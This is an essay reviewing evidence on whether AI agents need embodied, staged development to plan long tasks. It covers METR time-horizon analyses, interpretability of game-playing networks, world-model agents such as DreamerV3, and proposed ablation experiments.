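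In a direct test in 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and reconsider its own steps. Competition problems are short, however. On planning itself, Corrêa and colleagues think special training on reasoning problems probably explains why GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

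Yue and colleagues raised a serious objection in 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original versions solved more problems when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly make a model more reliable at using methods it had already learned from text, in which case the planning still came from people's writing.

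### Game agents that had nothing to read

Agents that learned without text offer a way to answer that objection. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. In 2025 Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, without a simulator to search with or an explicit planning procedure.

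Researchers trained simple detectors on the activity of a box-pushing agent's network. For each square, the detectors read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these readings formed routes that the agent tended to follow. The routes appeared before the agent moved, and grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time. The plans improved when the agent got extra computing steps before its first move.

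A detector can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also intervened. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added the activity pattern for the long route to the network. The agent usually took the long route, which is good evidence that these internal routes guide its actions. In the same year, Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network and found that, unlike conventional search, it had no single representation of the whole future board and seemed to plan for each box separately.

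Jenner and colleagues had found something similar in 2024 in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, when it chose moves in one pass without its usual search. They ran the network on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied its activity for one square into the run on the original position. In many puzzles, this disrupted the choice of move most when the copied activity was for the square where the player would move on the next turn, two half-moves later. A detector could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy, in positions the researchers had selected for having one clearly best line. Cruz reported in 2025 that the network could use information up to seven moves ahead, but that this depended heavily on the position.

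These networks show that practice can produce planning without a library. Each can play only one game with fixed rules, so they don't show that language models plan in the same way. Proponents of embodiment could fairly say that the Sokoban agent has a very simple simulated body, because it moves through a space and runs into walls. But that body never changes and the agent has no childhood, and the chess network has no location at all.

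### Written reasoning as search

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can propose a step, work out where it leads, reject it and try another. Liu and colleagues describe this as two choices in sequence:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, z is the written reasoning and a is the action. The model first generates the reasoning based on the history, then selects an action based on both. The network itself doesn't change. Some systems explore several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree and use an evaluator to score each branch.

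If models plan this way, they should plan worse when they can't write, and write more when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on the disguised tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Explicit search also helps smaller models. *PlanU* (2025) tested three of them on Blocksworld problems in which each action had a 20% chance of failing, and methods that searched a tree of possibilities did better than a single chain of reasoning.

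But written reasoning can look like search without working as search. In 2025, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks to find routes through mazes, using records of a real search procedure as the reasoning to imitate. Networks trained instead on records from unrelated mazes found routes about as well, and sometimes better. Extra text may therefore help partly by giving a network more computation, regardless of its content. These were small networks trained for one purpose, though, and it is harder to believe that a large model could fix a specific bug while reasoning about a different one.

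A language model can also plan a little without writing the plan down. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The model evidently chose a last word in advance and then wrote towards it.

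Later studies found this ability less general than the couplet suggests. Nainani and colleagues reported in 2025 that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the same kind of couplet by improvising. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes. The more capable ones represented a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it. In couplets, even the large models often identified a rhyme but seldom planned far ahead to reach it. A line of verse has only about ten words, so this hidden planning covers a much shorter span than scheduling a building project would. For plans with hundreds of steps, models probably do much of their planning in writing.

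### Plans kept in notes and software

The plan may also be partly outside the model. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, can store a list of sub-goals, run tests after each change, and show the model the list again each time. The model then only needs to take the next sensible step. If this explanation is right, the same model should complete longer tasks with a better harness, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and weaker models should gain the most.

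*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* uses language-model agents to translate a problem into PDDL, a formal language for actions and goals, and a conventional planning program to find the plan. On PlanBench, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 76.6% to 91.6%. With the same method, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the four datasets and over 90% on the other, much better than it did by itself. The language model's role is to describe the problem correctly, which is a large part of planning in practice.

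For Gemini-3-flash, however, the two methods differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested had no tools either, and some produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. External software can therefore replace a model's planning, but the best models don't always need it. The software also depends on the information it is given. If an agent never realises that the windows take ten weeks to arrive, its notes won't include a reminder to order them in April.

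Conventional planning programs are evidence against the claim that all planning requires embodied development. One such program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks by searching, using an ordinary processor and with no bodily experience or training on human text. But people had already chosen the relevant objects and actions and specified exactly what each action does, and nobody can give a builder such a description of a muddy site.

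### Fewer mistakes per step

The last explanation is that models may complete longer tasks because they make fewer mistakes at each step, even though they plan no better than before.

Because errors compound, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step independently succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs mistakes. To find the length at which an agent succeeds with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

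n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). At 99.9% per step, that horizon is about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times as long, even if the agent plans no further ahead.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether execution alone can limit a model. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model had nothing to decide. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

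The models also made mistakes more often as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the earlier turns. With a record free of mistakes, large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the models did, as though they were continuing a pattern of wrong answers. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not.

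When models could reason first, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude about 99.95%. That small difference would explain how GPT-5 could complete a task five times as long.

This is strong evidence that a model can fail a long task for reasons unrelated to planning, and a model that can complete longer tasks needn't have better foresight. But adding numbers from a given list involves almost no planning. Accuracy can explain why an agent follows a plan for longer without failing, but not how it forms the plan, such as how it decides which block to move.

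### What the gap between horizons shows

The step model also implies that the 50% horizon in METR's data should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever p is, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 is about 3.1. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the model in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life: if it has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

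Other models fit less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The largest gap appeared in late 2025, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is nearly 11 times shorter.

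If the model's risk of failure were constant, with a half-life of 289 minutes, it should have succeeded on about 94% of 27-minute tasks, not 80%. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, it should have succeeded 25% of the time, but METR's fitted curve implies about 40%. The model therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant risk predicts.

One interpretation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the risk to change:

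P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall level of risk, and κ determines how the risk changes as the task goes on. At κ = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people, which may mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of constant risk. But Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than METR's own, and it doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. At κ = 0.6 the ratio would be about 6.6, while Opus 4.5's ratio of 10.7 requires a κ of about 0.48, a discrepancy Ord found puzzling.

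Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure within each task, with a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 4.7. The longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy ones, so its risk of failure only appears to fall with time. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty even when they are similar in length, although people who work with METR dispute how much this changes the 80% horizon.

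Zhao (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* by using repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a comparable two-hour task. If the risk falls, the single attempt at the two-hour task should succeed more often. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk. The results for the five best models in METR's original data suggested a rising risk.

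That could mean errors accumulate, as in the addition experiment, or that longer tasks are disproportionately difficult for AI. The analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. On METR's newer tasks, the result for the best models disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. Zhao also acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so independent checks would be especially useful.

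The ratio may be partly an artefact. METR says its 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement, because the same two-parameter curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks. In a later note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes, and the ratio would be 3.5. That is an extreme case, but it means a ratio of 11 can't rule out a constant risk within each task.

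The ratio is therefore weak evidence about how models plan, but it does show that a single error rate for every step of every task is too simple to describe METR's published figures. A falling risk of error, uneven difficulty and a poorly fitting curve can each explain part of the gap, and none of them requires the agent to plan further ahead.

### Whether somebody needed a body

If models rely on what people have written, a weaker claim about embodiment can survive even if machines plan well without bodies:

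1. Agents built on language models use knowledge from people's writing to plan long tasks.
2. People acquired much of that knowledge through their bodies.
3. Nothing else could have supplied it.
4. Therefore, these agents need somebody's bodily experience, though not their own.

METR's results don't refute this, because every model in its tests had learned from an enormous amount of human text. Someone who has never been to sea can plan a voyage from charts, but only because sailors and surveyors made the charts. The difference from the original claim matters a great deal in practice. Engineers would have to put each machine through its own embodied development if the original claim were right, but if other people's experience is enough, any number of machines can learn from the same existing written records.

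The weakest premise is again that only bodily experience can supply the knowledge needed to plan. The Sokoban agent and the chess network learned to plan without any text to read. A defender can reply that people with bodies invented those games and programmed the rules, but in that sense every machine depends on people with bodies, even a pocket calculator. The premise is interesting only if it is about information that bodily experience alone can provide, and a building scheduler can get much of what it needs from other sources. A sensor can record how quickly concrete hardens at five degrees, and a database can record how late each supplier delivers.

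The premise is harder still to defend for purely digital work, because most writing about software describes software. A defender might reasonably answer that even programmers' words, such as "run", "hang", "crash", "push" and "pull", come from the body. But Gemini 3.1 Pro planned nearly as well when random strings replaced the names, so it doesn't seem to need such words in the problem itself. The experiment can't rule out that the model needed them during training, because Google trained it on ordinary language.

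Second-hand experience should also have gaps where people know how to do something but rarely write it down. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A shortage of text about the plan is unlikely to be the main problem, because people have written many instructions for making coffee. The model may choose the right next step but get the cup's position wrong. Poor visual perception would be enough to cause that error, even in an agent that had learned through embodied development.

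## Training experiments on bodies, action and staged learning

Developers usually change many things at once when they train an AI system, so it is hard to tell from the finished system which part of its training enabled it to plan. Researchers can test one factor by training two systems that differ only in that respect, such as whether they chose their own actions, and comparing what they can do afterwards. Researchers have studied most ingredients of embodied developmental learning through training experiments, but usually one at a time, and few of the final tests involve much planning.

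### Acting and watching

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of the kitten carousel experiment with artificial agents. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari video games. One agent in each pair played, and both learned from the record of its play, using the same method on the same examples in the same order. The two agents differed only in the random starting values of their networks and in which one chose the actions.

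The passive agents generally failed to learn from the same records their partners learned from. Both agents estimate how many points each action will lead to and take the action with the highest estimate. For example, an agent might overestimate the value of jumping off a ledge. If it is playing, it jumps, loses a life and lowers its estimate. A passive agent can keep the same mistake indefinitely if its partner hardly ever jumps, because the record rarely shows what happens. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents in a pair would on average have chosen different actions in more than three-quarters of situations.

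In a harsher version, the researchers copied an agent that had already been learning for some time. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy kept learning from the original's play. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly became worse than the original. When 10–20% of a passive agent's examples came from its own play, the gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared.

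This is good evidence that a machine can learn things by acting that it doesn't learn by watching, even when both learners see exactly the same things. But an Atari player barely has a body, and what the passive agents lacked was the chance to discover their own mistakes, which software tests can also provide. Passive agents came closer to matching their partners when the partners played more randomly, since the record then showed the results of more kinds of action. They also did much better when they learned to reproduce their partners' estimates instead of working out their own from the points scored.

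Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, gave passive learners an expert to imitate and got much better results. Each round of their task had five variables, A to E, connected by a new pattern of causes and effects. The agent had five turns to change variables and see the results, then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. During training, the agent never took a turn and only learned to predict the actions of an expert, which tested each variable and then used what it had found.

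To check that the agent was not just memorising patterns, the researchers left some out of the training data. D never affected E during training, even indirectly, but in the hardest test changing D was the best way to increase E. The agent still came close to the best possible reward, apparently by discovering the new link through experiments and then using it. When there were ten variables and a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations it had never seen the expert test.

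The same researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture made an object the right one to pick up. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the answer in each was one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then solve rounds in which the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations may help because they identify which of several coinciding features caused a result.

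These findings are compatible with the Atari results. Lampinen's agents could copy an expert, had unlimited fresh examples, and could act for themselves after training. The passive Atari agents had to infer from another agent's scores which actions were worth taking. Watching may therefore be enough to learn a well-demonstrated method, but much less reliable for working out a good method oneself. Lampinen and colleagues agree that active learning is often more effective. Their tasks were very small, and after a few experiments the agent had little left to plan.

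### Imitation with some practice

Later researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of learning. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with small language models that learn by imitating expert demonstrations. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposed several actions the expert had not taken. The researchers carried out these actions in the environment and recorded what happened, without giving any reward.

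Two training methods used the records. In one, the model learned to predict the result of each action before it learned to imitate the expert. In the other, it wrote an explanation of why the expert's action had turned out better than its own, then learned from the explanations. The table gives success rates for the largest of the three main models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Imitation only | With predicted results | With explanations |
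|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (trip itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

TravelPlanner is the most relevant of these tests because an itinerary has to satisfy many constraints at once, such as a total budget. The model's success rate there nearly doubled, even though it had no body. Success on the household tasks rose by fewer percentage points, but those tasks had less room for improvement after imitation training.

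The explanations seem to help because they describe real results. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate fell to 74.2% on ALFWorld and 25.0% on WebShop, both worse than plain imitation. On the three tests where the researchers later added reinforcement learning, models that had started with early experience still outperformed those that had started with imitation alone.

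However, the experiment had no yoked control, which would be a model trained on the same records without having proposed the actions. The models with early experience were trained on the results of many actions that were missing from the imitators' data, so they had more information as well as more practice. A yoked model might have gained just as much. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to know what happens after a departure from the expert's plan, but not that the learner has to make the departure itself.

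### A simulated body and no human text

Unlike the language models in these experiments, which had all learned from human writing, the agent DreamerV3 learned without human text or recordings of human players. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained it to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Diamonds lie deep underground, and to get one the player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe, smelt iron and so on. Experienced people take about 20 minutes.

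DreamerV3 sees the world through the eyes of a character that walks, jumps and digs, so it has a simulated body. It learns in a loop:

1. A network called the actor plays the game, and the system stores what it sees, does and earns.
2. A world model learns from these records to predict what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get.
3. Starting from stored moments, the actor tries out actions inside the world model, in imagined sequences of 16 steps.
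4. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward would follow after the imagined sequence ends.
5. The training algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic expected, and less likely if they led to less.
6. The improved actor plays again and collects new records, which improve the world model.

All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Three other reinforcement learning methods found none. Like the Sokoban and chess networks, DreamerV3 learned without human text, but its task required a much longer sequence of dependent steps.

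Still, the agent obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes by the end of training, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The game had also been simplified, with crafting reduced to a single command. Breaking a block normally means holding down a button for up to several hundred steps, which an agent that starts with random actions would practically never do, so the researchers made blocks break much faster.

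It is also doubtful how far ahead DreamerV3 looked. When it plays, the actor picks each action without simulating what comes next, so any planning took place earlier, in training. The return that it tries to maximise is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is 0.997. A reward's weight therefore halves with every 231 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds. The weight of a diamond 20 minutes away has halved about 104 times, so the diamond has practically no influence on what the agent does when it chops its first tree.

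The agent got that far because it earned a reward for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. The milestones came from an existing competition, and the people who chose them knew which items a player needs. An agent rewarded this way could reach the diamond without having planned for it while collecting the first log.

DreamerV3 nevertheless counts against the view that an agent must develop in stages. Its body had its full abilities from the start, and it trained without easier tasks first, although some earlier Minecraft agents had needed a curriculum that adapted to their progress. The experiment doesn't show whether the simulated body helped, because the researchers did not train a comparable agent without one.

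### Video first and action later

Another approach is to train a system on a large amount of video and then on a small amount of data about actions. Pezzulo and colleagues criticise this broader pattern. They write that in current embodied AI, people select most of the training data, and the system acts for itself only in a later, much shorter stage. Animals act from the beginning. If that order matters, systems trained mostly on video should be poor at using what they learned from it to choose actions.

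*V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a good test of this prediction. Researchers at Meta trained a network on over a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict an abstract description of what was missing. They then trained it on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements, so that it could learn how each movement changes the scene. People operated the arm by remote control, so the network did not choose any of the movements.

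The resulting system could move objects with robot arms in places it had never seen, without rewards or training on the particular tasks (*World Models*, 2026). To choose a movement, it predicted the results of hundreds of possible movements, made the one whose result would look most like a picture of the goal, and looked again. It succeeded in about 65–80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

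The system therefore chose its actions using a world model it had learned almost entirely by watching. But its planning horizon was very short. In the main robot tests it searched one small movement ahead at a time, and a whole pick-and-place task took fewer than twenty movements. It also needed pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the object in the gripper. People had therefore already divided the task into parts, which is much of the difficulty in planning a long task.

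Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta, argue in *Embodied AI Agents* that language models are inefficient at planning physical actions over long horizons because they are trained to predict every detail of a text. They are making the case for their company's own approach, and the robot results do not yet support it because the experiments involved no long-horizon planning.

Minecraft provides a longer task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then let it practise inside its own world model. It never interacted with the real game during training. Over 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and the blocks were as hard to break as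 in the standard game.

The similar success rates of Dreamer 4 and DreamerV3 are not comparable, because the episodes, controls and training data differed. A better comparison is between Dreamer 4 and a version that used the same world model and recordings but only imitated the players. Dreamer 4 also practised inside the world model, and it did better, especially at the harder milestones. This supports the view that an agent learns more when it tries out its own actions, and suggests that it can do some of this inside a model.

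The world model itself needed little information about actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included the players' key presses and mouse movements, it gained at least 85% of the improvement in prediction that a complete record would have provided. It could also partly predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in unlabelled video. An agent may therefore be able to learn much of what it needs to know about its world from video, without acting, and use a small amount of action data to connect that knowledge to its own controls.

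However, Dreamer 4 can't show that an agent could learn to plan without anyone acting. People had played all the games it watched, and during the tests a fixed list of prompts specified which item to get next, so it didn't have to outline the plan itself.

### Newborn chicks and artificial agents

Comparisons between animals and machines are usually unfair because the two have very different experiences. Justin Wood and his colleagues avoid this problem by raising newborn chicks in chambers where nearly everything they see comes from two screens. In experiments published in 2013, Wood showed each chick a single virtual object from a narrow range of angles during its first week. Chicks become attached to such an object and stay near it. In the second week, the screens showed that object from new angles alongside a different object. Most chicks still preferred the familiar object, so they could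 recognise it from views they had never seen.

The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber for machines. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around the chamber. They trained a general-purpose vision network on these recordings, using only the fact that images close together in time usually show the same thing. The network, too, learned to recognise the object from new angles.

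A network with no control over the camera therefore learned the same kind of recognition as the chicks. This supports the claim in *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* that a flexible learner can acquire object perception from the kind of view that a body provides. It gives weaker support to the idea that the learner itself has to move the body. In the theory, the body also plays a role before birth, when it generates the activity that first organises the cortex, and this experiment included nothing comparable.

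In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023), artificial agents controlled their own movement and learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for curiosity. Like the newborn chicks they were compared with, the agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with. Almost all the chicks recognised it from new angles, but the agents mostly recognised it only from angles close to those they had seen.

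Together, the two machine studies show only that having a body and moving it freely aren't enough to produce chick-like recognition. They don't show that watching is better than acting, because they used different networks, learning methods and tests. The researchers used a simple classifier to find out what the vision network had learned, whereas the agents had to show their preference by moving.

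None of these experiments tested planning. A chick walking towards a familiar object has one obvious course of action, and its success depends on what it can recognise. Researchers could test planning in the same chambers by giving animals tasks that require a detour, but the published comparisons between chicks and machines are mainly about perception and attachment.

### Bodies that grow and lessons in order

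Human infants learn while their bodies change, which robots almost never do. Josh Bongard's 2011 paper, *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, tested whether such changes help simulated robots learn to walk to a light. An evolutionary program kept the best control networks in each generation and varied them at random. One group of robots had legs throughout. In the other, each robot began life legless and eel-like, then grew legs. Over the generations, this early stage became shorter until the robots had legs from the start.

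The robots that began eel-like and gained legs later evolved a good way of walking sooner than those that always had legs, and their gaits coped better with disturbances. An eel-like robot cannot fall over, so it can learn to head for the light before it has to balance. That is a sensible reason to expect staged development to make learning faster and more reliable, but staged development was not necessary for walking, since the robots that always had legs could learn to walk too.

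Later work suggests that the benefit depends on how hard the task is. Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020) compared growing and fixed bodies in simulated robots with four, six and eight legs, and found that growth helped more where walking was harder to learn. Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2018) let soft simulated robots change during their lifetimes, and the robots evolved bodies that worked well under many different kinds of control. These results are about movement, though. Walking towards a visible light takes no foresight, and a growing body could make walking easier to learn without affecting planning.

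Researchers can also stage lessons without changing a body. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a small neural network learned a complicated artificial grammar only if it began with simple sentences or a short memory. The finding seemed to explain why children might benefit from starting with limited abilities. But in 1999, Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce the advantage, and their networks often learned better when trained on the full language from the start.

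The BabyLM Challenge has tested ordered lessons on a larger scale since 2023. Competitors train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear by early adolescence, and many have tried ordering the text from easy to hard. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported that most of these attempts in the first challenge failed, though a few produced modest gains, and that changes to the network's design worked better. In the second year, competitors could also train on pictures with captions, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models.

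This is some evidence against the view that machines need to learn in a childlike order, but it is limited because sorting sentences by difficulty is a poor imitation of childhood. A child's lessons get harder partly because the child can do more, and parents adjust what they say in response. In 2025 the organisers added a category in which a model can learn by interacting with a teacher, which is somewhat closer to how children learn. But the challenge tests mostly grammar and language understanding, so we would learn little about planning even from a successful curriculum.

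### Whether practice carries over

If bodily experience teaches people to plan in general, not just to move, then practice in one setting should help in others. Several teams looked for this effect in 2025 by training language models on games and then testing them on unrelated tasks.

The most relevant result comes from *lmgame-Bench* (2025), in which Hu, Huo and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a single game, such as Sokoban. The model also got better at games it had not practised and at planning problems outside the games, including Blocksworld. Sokoban and Blocksworld are very similar, since both require moving objects in an order that keeps later moves possible. The result is good evidence that practice at planning can transfer between puzzles, but it doesn't show that such practice would help with tasks like scheduling a building project.

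Other experiments found broader effects, though not on planning. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model played Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, against copies of itself. It improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning, more than a model that had imitated 25,000 records of expert play, which is consistent with the pattern that models learn more from practice than from imitation. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie and colleagues reported that practising simple arcade-style games such as Snake improved a model's answers to mathematics questions with pictures.

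These experiments used Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the training rewards are random. Part of the gain may therefore come from skills the models already had, as Yue and colleagues' comparison also suggested. This objection applies less to the self-play result where it includes a comparison with imitation, but that comparison was between two kinds of training on a card game, which doesn't require a body.

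There is less evidence about simulated homes. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang and colleagues (2023) had an agent explore a simulated household and do chores, then trained language models on the records. The models improved at a range of tasks, but many involved household activities or tracking objects, which were close to their training data. Zhang and colleagues' tests of transfer were similarly narrow. Early experience raised the 8B model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 63.3% to as much as 78.1%. On software-tool tasks altered so that some functions or details were missing, or the input was very long, the same model improved only from 6.7% to 8.0%.

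So practice in one environment can improve planning in a similar one, and some kinds of practice improve reasoning more widely. But none of these results shows whether experience in a simulated body improves planning in work unrelated to bodies, such as a long programming project.

### The comparison that is missing

Each of these experiments lacks something needed to test whether long-horizon planning requires embodied developmental learning. The paired Atari agents had matched experience but no developing body. Bongard's robots did have developing bodies, but their task required no planning. DreamerV3 learned a long task through a simulated body, but without stages, and it was not compared with a similar agent that lacked the body. None of the experiments compared two otherwise identical agents, one trained through a staged bodily history and the other through an equal amount of informative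 digital practice, on long projects unrelated to either kind of training.

A difference between two such agents would be hard to attribute to differences in data, model size or computing power. Without that comparison, a defender of embodied development can still say that no machine has developed in the right way, and a sceptic can answer that there is no experimental evidence that such development would help with long plans. Fung and colleagues describe learning as humans do, through rich sensory experience, as an area researchers are still exploring. They say current embodied systems have bodies mainly to do physical work and deal with people more easily.

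## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run the missing comparison between embodied and digital training, and some cheaper experiments would also narrow the dispute. A few of these designs come from published work. Musculus and colleagues proposed a climbing wall for studying how children plan, and Serino and Ossmy proposed controlled trials of children's toys and simulations of learners with altered bodies. The other designs are new suggestions, although most borrow methods developed for other purposes.

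### Why a success is more informative than a failure

In an ablation study, researchers remove one ingredient from a learner's training and test whether the learner still acquires an ability. If it does, that learner didn't need the ingredient. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) mentions a similar experiment on humans, in which the 13th-century Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II reportedly had children raised without any language to find out which one they knew from birth. Researchers can now run this kind of experiment on machine learners without harming anyone.

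The best language models of 2022 had trained on about a thousand times as much language as a typical child gets. If such a model planned well, that would refute the claim that no agent can learn to plan without bodily experience, because the claim covers all agents, however much language they have trained on. It would not show that a child could do the same, because a child has far less language to learn from.

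A failure is much harder to interpret. Warstadt and Bowman list several things that people have and typical language models lack, including sensory and motor input, interaction with other agents, and the rhythm and melody of speech. If a disembodied system fails at a six-month project, the cause could be any of these gaps, a poor memory, a small network or too little practice. To attribute the failure to the lack of embodied development, researchers would need to test a system with every other relevant advantage. Even then, its failure would show only that one kind of system needs embodied development.

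*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that language models stay flexible much later in learning than people do. This was strong evidence against the view that experience alone inevitably makes later language learning harder, but only weak evidence that innate mechanisms are needed to explain why people find it harder.

When a model deprived of one advantage fails a test, Warstadt and Bowman recommend giving it other advantages and testing it again. If an agent without a body fails a long planning task but then succeeds with better notes, it didn't need a body for that task.

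### Training agents with every combination of ingredients

A factorial study could train agents with every combination of the four ingredients that seem most important here: human text, the agent's own action, a spatial body and staged growth. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 kinds of agent. In a related proposal, Serino and Ossmy would vary a simulated learner's motor abilities, the objects around it and the social feedback it gets, then test any promising result with real infants.

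Agents that lack an ingredient should get a substitute, so that they don't simply get less training:

- Agents without human text read an equal amount of text that simple programs generate, such as activity logs.
- Agents that don't act learn from the record of another agent's actions.
- Agents without a spatial body work in a digital environment, such as a file system, instead of a simulated house.
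- Agents without staged growth have all their abilities from the start. A digital agent can also grow in stages, by starting with three commands and gradually gaining more.

All 16 kinds of agent get the same number of observations and the same amount of computation. The final test takes place in an unfamiliar world, such as an invented supply network where the agent must place orders, wait for deliveries and deal with breakdowns over hundreds of steps. The researchers show the goal as a target state because some of the agents can't read. A simple program that always takes whichever next step looks best provides a minimum score.

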